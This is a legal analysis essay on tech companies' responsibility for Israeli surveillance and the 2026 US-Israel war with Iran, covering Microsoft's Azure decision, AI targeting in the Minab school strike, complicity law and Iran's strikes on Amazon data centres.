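A report by Francesca Albanese, the UN Special Rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, went further than any of the companies' own reviews. In it, she argues that Israel's economy of occupation has become an "economy of genocide", and she names 48 corporate actors. The Human Rights Council discussed the report, A/HRC/59/23, on 3 July 2025 (Rodríguez Santillán, 2025, *HRC59*). Special rapporteurs are independent experts, and their findings are not binding.

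Albanese's legal argument starts from the Guiding Principles, under which companies must respect human rights whether or not the state does. She also relies on the International Court of Justice's July 2024 advisory opinion that Israel's presence in the occupied territories is unlawful and that states must not help to maintain it. She concludes that companies should withdraw, because better due diligence cannot remedy involvement in a situation that is unlawful as a whole. Computer Weekly reports her view that companies including IBM, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Palantir would have left "long ago" if they had done proper due diligence. Companies that stay, and their executives, risk liability for complicity in international crimes.

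The second step is the hardest to defend as existing law. The court addressed states and international organisations, and a state's duty not to assist an unlawful occupation does not automatically become a company's duty to leave. Albanese needs the non-binding Guiding Principles to connect the two. Her case is strongest for services that directly support a practice the court condemned, such as the discriminatory restrictions on Palestinians' movement, and weaker for general office software.

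Albanese's allegations differ by company. She writes that IBM has run a population database that stores biometric data on Palestinians and supports the permit system. She alleges that Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon give Israel almost government-wide access to cloud and AI technology, and that their infrastructure helped when the military's own cloud became overloaded in October 2023. She says only that there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that Palantir supplied predictive policing technology and its AI platform for battlefield data. UN inquiries commonly use this standard, but it is well below what a criminal conviction requires.

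Albanese called for companies to cut ties with Israel and for their executives to be held accountable, Middle East Eye reported. Israel rejected her report as legally groundless. The United States sanctioned Albanese on 9 July 2025, accusing her of "lawfare" against American and Israeli persons. Other UN experts called the sanctions an attack on the UN human rights system, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN experts condemn US sanctions on Special Rapporteur Francesca Albanese*.

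### The workers' campaigns

Employees had made a similar argument for years. No Tech for Apartheid organises workers at Google and Amazon, and No Azure for Apartheid does so at Microsoft. Both hold that the companies' services make a real contribution to Israeli crimes, that management has known this at least since employees and UN bodies began warning it, and that a company that continues anyway is complicit. These points roughly follow the legal elements of aiding a crime, although courts differ on whether knowledge is enough or the helper must also want the crime to succeed. The campaigns have strong evidence that they warned management, but their evidence that the services contributed to specific crimes has the same gap as the press reports.

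More than 1,700 Google and Amazon employees signed petitions in 2021 and 2022 to cancel Nimbus, according to breached.company's *The winking mechanism*. In March 2024 Google fired Eddie Hatfield, who had interrupted a speech by the head of Google Israel. After sit-ins at its offices in April, Google dismissed about 50 people, saying they had disrupted its workplaces, and the Nimbus contract remained in place.

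The Microsoft workers asked the company to audit and disclose all its ties with Israel's military and government, and to end Azure contracts that could implicate it in violations of international law. A dozen employees lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests, The New Arab reported. Microsoft disabled the services less than a month after a sit-in in Smith's office. No Azure for Apartheid claimed the decision as a victory but complained, in a statement carried by techyes, that it affected a small part of the services to a single unit and left the "vast majority" of the contract in place. The protests made it harder for Microsoft to drop the issue, but the Guardian's revelations were probably the more direct cause of the decision, since Smith credited them with informing the review.

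### Which demands rest on binding law

Human rights organisations want different things from Microsoft. In *Palestine* (2025), Human Rights Watch welcomed the September decision as a first step and asked the company to review all its business with Israeli authorities. Amnesty International, Access Now and their co-signatories want Microsoft to suspend services if there is evidence that they contribute to grave abuses, and ask how it will compensate Palestinians. On 7 December 2026, the eve of Microsoft's annual meeting, a coalition of legal groups called for an independent investigation of all its contracts with the Israeli government that may contribute to serious violations. In Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), the coalition also asked Microsoft to end services that are only "potentially" contributing to violations, a lower threshold than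 Access Now's.

Privacy International, which published a joint report with the Dutch peace organisation PAX in June 2026, directs many of its demands at governments. In *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?*, it asks for clear and transparent contracts, regulation of data brokers and an end to the use of national security law to avoid scrutiny. It adds that companies should perhaps turn down government contracts if they cannot get safeguards into them.

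| Demand | Who makes it | Basis today |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the findings of the Covington review | Access Now, Tech Justice Law | Microsoft's own promise of August 2025 |
| Review all business with Israeli authorities | Human Rights Watch, Access Now | UN Guiding Principles, including heightened due diligence; not binding |
| End services that contribute to abuses | Access Now, Tech Justice Law | Binding where the service breaks national law, for example by aiding a crime; otherwise the Guiding Principles |
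| Provide reparations | Access Now | Guiding Principles, unless a court finds the company liable |
| Make government contracts transparent | Privacy International | Mostly a proposal for new rules |
| Stop unlawful processing of Palestinians' data in the Netherlands | Eko and The Rights Forum | EU data protection law, which binds companies directly |

The demand with the clearest basis in binding law therefore rests on data protection law rather than IHL. Eko, a corporate watchdog, and The Rights Forum, a Dutch human rights group, took it to the Dutch data protection authority on 7 December. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reports that the two groups rely on a whistleblower's evidence about Al Munasseq, an Israeli government app through which Palestinians apply for permits to work, pray or see a doctor. Permit holders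 must prove they have returned to the West Bank by sending a selfie with their phone's location switched on.

Amnesty's Security Lab examined the material and confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's Dutch cloud services, according to Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*. The complainants also warn that the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking. They do not claim to have proved that the app is used this way, according to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026). Microsoft said it took the allegations seriously and would answer regulators' questions, but that, for data protection reasons, it does not monitor customers' workloads.

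The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people wherever they live and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's annual turnover (Yakın Doğu Haber, *Sızdırılan belgeler Microsoft'un İsrail'in gözetleme altyapısındaki rolünü ortaya çıkardı*, 2026). The complainants argue that Microsoft has no valid legal basis for processing the data. But the regulation places the duty to have such a basis mainly on the "controller", who decides why and how to process data, and here that is probably the Israeli government. Microsoft may well be only a "processor" acting on the government's behalf, with narrower duties.

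### What Microsoft's terms of service achieved

Microsoft's decision is good evidence that voluntary standards can have some effect. The company had a written rule and the power to suspend service, and it used both against a military customer during a war. But it acted only after journalists found what its first review had missed, and it decided for itself what to investigate and what to publish. In August 2025 it promised to share the factual findings of the review. The summary it released ten months later does not name the unit or list the services it disabled.

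Microsoft's standard may have had little effect on the surveillance beyond changing which company hosted the recordings. Within days of the Guardian's report, Unit 8200 appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon. Microsoft's own summary mentions the reported move to a competitor. If the plan went ahead, the recordings went to a company whose Nimbus contract reportedly forbids it to suspend service for a breach of its terms.

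A code that all the large cloud companies joined would make such a move harder, but only if they also stopped signing contracts that rule out suspending service. Israel had enough bargaining power to get that clause from two of the world's largest cloud providers. A government could override the clause by law, for example by extending export controls to cloud services, and the suppliers would then have to refuse service despite the contract.

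## AI suppliers and Amazon data centres in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used targeting software from Palantir and, reportedly, a language model from Anthropic, which was then in an open dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its product. A day later, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. The war therefore raised the legal questions of whether a supplier's staff can be guilty of a crime when an attack goes wrong and whether the enemy may attack the supplier.

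### Maven, Claude and the school in Minab

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to recognise objects in drone video. Palantir now supplies a much larger system of the same name that combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence and proposes targets to officers. Buzatu cites a Washington Post report that AI-enabled systems helped US forces identify, locate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) attributes that role to Maven.

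Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly running inside Maven at the time. *Code of War* (Bechrakis, 2026) also cites reports that the military used Claude to support operations against Iran. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said he would keep Claude in military systems for up to six months while the Pentagon cut its ties with Anthropic. Claude's role in any particular strike is not publicly known.

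On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the fullest account of the cause, a Bloomberg investigation published in September. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. Erfan's headline is too strong, because AI is one of four causes in this account. Over-reliance is also a fault in how people used a system, and does not necessarily mean that the system misidentified the school.

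The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike but delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July.

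### The suppliers' case

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, set out the company's basic position in its 2020 stock-market prospectus. He wrote that Silicon Valley's engineers may know more than most people about software, but "they do not know more about how society should be organized". Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, made a similar point during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, when he asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. On this view, a supplier that vetoes military uses makes a decision that belongs to voters.

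Palantir makes a narrower claim about Minab, that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That may be right, but outsiders cannot check it while the Pentagon withholds its review. By November, Palantir was also promoting its work on civilian protection in Washington, TIME reported in *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). A company that sells software partly by promoting its benefits to civilians will find it harder to argue that harm to civilians is purely the customer's concern.

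Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, The Next Web reported that month.

A human decision satisfies the law only if the person has enough time to make it. Buzatu calculates that even 500 recommendations a day, half the reported number, would take 125 to 250 hours to review at 15 to 30 minutes each. That would require 16 to 32 reviewers across three shifts, not counting commanders and lawyers. The Pentagon may have had such a team, but public reports do not describe one, and Anthropic apparently could not see whether it existed. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that states should have to show that their use is lawful, and that companies should give them the transparency they need to do so.

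### What "lawful use" leaves to the customer

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted every AI contract to permit "any lawful use", according to *What does "any lawful use" of AI in war mean?* (Jones, 2026). The three main American AI companies responded differently.

Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, refused to drop two limits on the use of Claude. The limits barred mass surveillance of Americans and powering weapons that act without any human involvement, even if the government considered such uses lawful.

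OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024. It later agreed to classified work under negotiated terms, and Bechrakis notes that it has revised its safeguards more than once. According to OpenAI's summary, the February 2026 agreement allows the system to be used for all lawful purposes, but bars it from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. This limit therefore depends partly on rules the department can change.

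Google dropped its published commitment against AI for weapons in February 2025. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had signed a classified agreement for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly discouraged domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons but gave Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

A clause permitting "all lawful purposes" does not permit war crimes, but in practice the customer decides what is lawful, usually in secret, and the supplier has little basis for objecting. As far as anyone knows, Anthropic's limits would not have helped at Minab either. The school was not in the United States, and nobody has reported that a weapon selected it without human involvement. Neither Anthropic's two limits nor Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance requires an army to verify its targets.

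When negotiations failed, the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". It relied on two separate legal designations, so the company challenged them in two courts. A judge in San Francisco blocked the government's action in March and found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude a national-security risk. The ruling supports restrictions on the use of Claude by the military and by contractors in their Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

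The case concerns American procurement law, so it does not settle what humanitarian law requires of a supplier. But it shows that a company can lose a customer by setting limits, which makes voluntary limits a weak protection for civilians.

### Why a state's responsibility does not exclude the supplier's

Karp and Luckey have a good argument about who should set military policy, but it does not rule out supplier responsibility, because an elected government cannot authorise a war crime. A state and an individual can also be responsible for the same act under international law. Under Article 25(4) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), individual criminal responsibility does not affect the responsibility of states.

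The clearest precedent is from March 1946, when a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that had supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz. The court convicted the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, of supplying the gas knowing that the SS would use it to kill people. Both were businessmen, and neither had chosen the victims. The court acquitted their technician, Joachim Drosihn, after hearing that he could not influence or prevent the deliveries. On this precedent, an AI company's senior managers are more exposed to criminal liability than an engineer with no say over the contract.

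The ICC tries only natural persons, so it could not try Palantir or Anthropic, but it could in principle try their staff. *Of Code and Consequence* recounts that states negotiating the Rome Statute rejected a proposal to include companies. In practice the court mostly lacks jurisdiction over Minab, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Statute. It would need a referral from the UN Security Council, Iran's consent, or a suspect who is a national of a member state. National courts have their own rules.

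### Complicity in a mistaken strike

A prosecutor who charged a supplier's manager over Minab would have to prove three things.

**An underlying war crime.** The Rome Statute criminalises *intentionally* directing attacks against civilians, civilian objects or schools. If officers sincerely believed the building was still a military site, they lacked that intent, and Article 32 makes such a mistake of fact a defence. The strike could still have violated IHL, because relying on old images when newer ones were available could easily breach the duty to verify targets. The United States would then be responsible for a violation, but there might be no war crime for a supplier to assist.

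Newsweek's account complicates this because it lists ignored warnings among the causes. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted in the *Galić* case that recklessness towards civilians can be enough for a war crime. If officers had been told that the building might be a school and attacked without checking, a court applying that standard might find that they committed one. The ICC has generally read its statute more strictly.

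Under customary law, assistance must have a substantial effect on the crime. If Maven proposed the school as a target, or displayed it as part of a military compound, its contribution was probably substantial. The case is weaker if officers took the target from an older list and used Maven only to schedule the strike. There is too little public information to judge Claude's contribution.

Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute requires that a person who assists a crime act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Customary law, which many national and international courts have applied, requires only that the person knew the assistance would contribute to the crime. A company that sells targeting software for profit rarely wants its customer to bomb schools, so the outcome of a case can depend on which standard the court applies.

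The Rome Statute offers a second route in Article 25(3)(d), which covers people who contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose. It can be enough that they know what the group intends. Aksenova (2021), in *Corporate Complicity in International Criminal Law*, examines this provision in connection with European arms sales to the coalition fighting in Yemen. Rethinking SLIC, in *An Arms Trade Case at the International Criminal Court*, expects prosecutors to prefer this lower standard. But it also requires a group that intends a crime. An air force that mistakes a school for a barracks does not meet that requirement, and there is no sign that anyone at Palantir or Anthropic knew about the school on the first day of the war.

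Chatham House similarly concludes that, for AI in general, there may be limited scope to hold individuals criminally responsible unless they know that a weapon is misidentifying civilians as lawful targets.

### How warnings could change the answer

Suppose that after Minab, investigators show Palantir and the army that the software regularly labels military buildings converted to civilian use as active bases. The army keeps approving the software's recommendations without checking them and hits more schools. Palantir's managers read the reports and keep supplying the system unchanged.

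The officers could no longer plausibly call each strike an honest mistake. If they know that civilians will be hit in the ordinary course of events, they may have the intent that the Rome Statute requires. The managers would know what their product was helping to do, and that knowledge could be enough under customary law. Their purpose would still be hard to prove at the ICC, although Article 25(3)(d) might now apply.

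*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased after the US military introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the technology reduced harm. These findings give suppliers reason to test their products and question their customers, but they are not the specific warning required, because they do not show that a particular unit is committing crimes. They also do not prove that AI caused the increase.

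Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to go further and adapt command responsibility and accessory liability to AI targeting. They reject strict liability, which would punish people regardless of what they knew. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative* (2025) points out that targeting errors usually come from a chain of human and machine failures, so accountability should cover the whole system. That description fits Minab well, but system-wide accountability is hard to reconcile with criminal law, where prosecutors have to prove what each defendant knew.

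Cases outside AI show how differently national systems treat companies. Sweden charged two former leaders of the oil company Lundin with complicity in war crimes in Sudan. They deny the charges, and their trial opened in September 2023. In France a company can itself be a defendant, and in January 2024 the highest court upheld a charge of complicity in crimes against humanity against the cement maker Lafarge over its payments to armed groups in Syria. In the United States, Falun Gong practitioners brought a civil suit against Cisco, alleging that it helped China build a surveillance system used to persecute them. An appeals court let the suit proceed in 2023, and in January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review that decision. Cisco's case is the closest to AI because the company allegedly adapted its technology to the customer's purpose.

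### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Sources disagree about when Iran hit Amazon's data centres. The best evidence is Amazon's status page, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. It put the first impact in the United Arab Emirates at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March, or 4:30 p.m. in Dubai. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* also gives 1 March but says "before sunrise", perhaps because of the time difference. Amazon at first referred only to "objects". It confirmed drone strikes late on 2 March Pacific time, already 3 March in the Gulf, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. This may explain why some sources give later dates. Drones hit two sites in the Emirates directly, and a near miss damaged a third in Bahrain.

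A data centre is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it would offer a definite military advantage. Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon are not enough to make its data centres military objectives. Just Security stresses that the particular building must serve the military, now or in its planned future use. A centre that runs targeting software during the war would qualify, but having trained that software years earlier would not be enough by itself.

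No public evidence shows that any army was using these three sites. American rules generally require contractors to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on Pentagon premises, which makes storage in the Gulf less likely. AI processing is more plausible, because armies want computing power near the fighting to reduce delay.

The prevailing view is that an attacker who is unsure whether a data centre is a military objective must treat it as civilian. Iranian state television reportedly said that the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. If that was their purpose, the strikes were unlawful, because an attacker has to verify a target before striking it. But The Intercept (2026) translates the verb as "highlight", which would imply that Iran thought it already knew the centres' role. The Iranian news agency Tasnim later listed dozens of sites,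 including Microsoft and Google data centres, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". American ownership alone does not make any of them a military objective.

If the sites did serve US forces, an attack on them would still have to be proportionate. States disagree about how to judge this when soldiers and civilians share a building. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so they do not count damage to civilian servers inside it. The ICRC says that damage should count as civilian harm. The US position would therefore make it easier for Iran to justify bombing Amazon's data centres.

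On either view, most of the known disruption may not count as civilian harm in a proportionality assessment. *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) reports outages at banks, payment firms and the taxi service Careem. Inconvenience does not count as civilian harm, and lawyers have not settled whether a loss of function does. A foreseeable death in a hospital that lost its records would count. If the military's data is backed up elsewhere, destroying one site brings less military advantage to weigh against civilian harm.

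Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, conclude that the strikes were likely war crimes. They argue that there is no public sign of military use, and that missiles or drones cannot hit only the military servers in a building that also holds civilian ones. This is a good case that the strikes were unlawful, but to find that they were war crimes, a court would also need to know what Iran's commanders believed and on what information, as at Minab. Just Security is more cautious, saying that the strikes violated IHL if the sites had no current or planned military use, and that the public record does not settle whether they did.

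The ICRC recommends separating military and civilian infrastructure. Governments are legally required to do this where feasible, as part of their duty to protect civilians from attacks. Separation is possible for at least some work, since Amazon already makes self-contained modular data centres for the Pentagon and South Korea built its own military data centre.

### When a company's engineers may be attacked

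Staff in a data centre that becomes a military objective remain civilians, and the attacker has to count their expected deaths in the proportionality assessment. They lose their own protection only by participating directly in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three conditions. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, either in one step or as an integral part of a coordinated operation. It must also be designed to cause that harm in support of one side against another.

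| Person | Harm | Direct causation | Support for one side | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote maintainer who keeps an army's rented servers running | Usually too general | No, several steps from any attack | Often weak, since other customers get the same service | Protected |
| Engineer posted with a unit | Depends on the task | Only if the task is integral to a particular operation | Usually yes | Protected during routine repairs; doubtful when restoring a targeting feed in mid-attack |
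| Person tuning target recommendations | Yes, if attacks rely on them | Strong for a planned attack, weak for general improvements | Yes | Probably unprotected while working on a planned attack |

Whether an engineer is participating directly in hostilities depends on the work they do, wherever they do it. Someone who selects targets from an office in Virginia may be participating directly. An engineer who fixes laptops at a forward base is protected from direct attack, though being there puts them in far more danger of being killed lawfully as incidental harm.

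Tuning AI models is the hardest case because the same work can prepare one attack or improve a product for years. *In the Line of Fire* (2026), by O'Grady and three other lawyers at Mayer Brown, calls it arguable that refining models for targeting counts as direct participation in hostilities. Under the ICRC's narrow test, it should count only when the work is tied to a specific operation. An enemy commander may not apply that distinction so carefully, and will rarely know what an engineer is working on.

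Losing protection from attack is different from breaking the law. If an army runs its targeting software in an Amazon data centre, the building may become a lawful target even though Amazon has violated no rule of IHL. An engineer who participates directly in hostilities does not breach IHL by doing so, but a captor can try the engineer under its national law, because civilians do not have a soldier's immunity for taking part in fighting. A manager at headquarters who knowingly helps an army commit war crimes can also be tried. But if the manager does not participate directly in hostilities, he or she keeps a civilian's protection from attack, and the enemy may not bomb the office to punish the crime.
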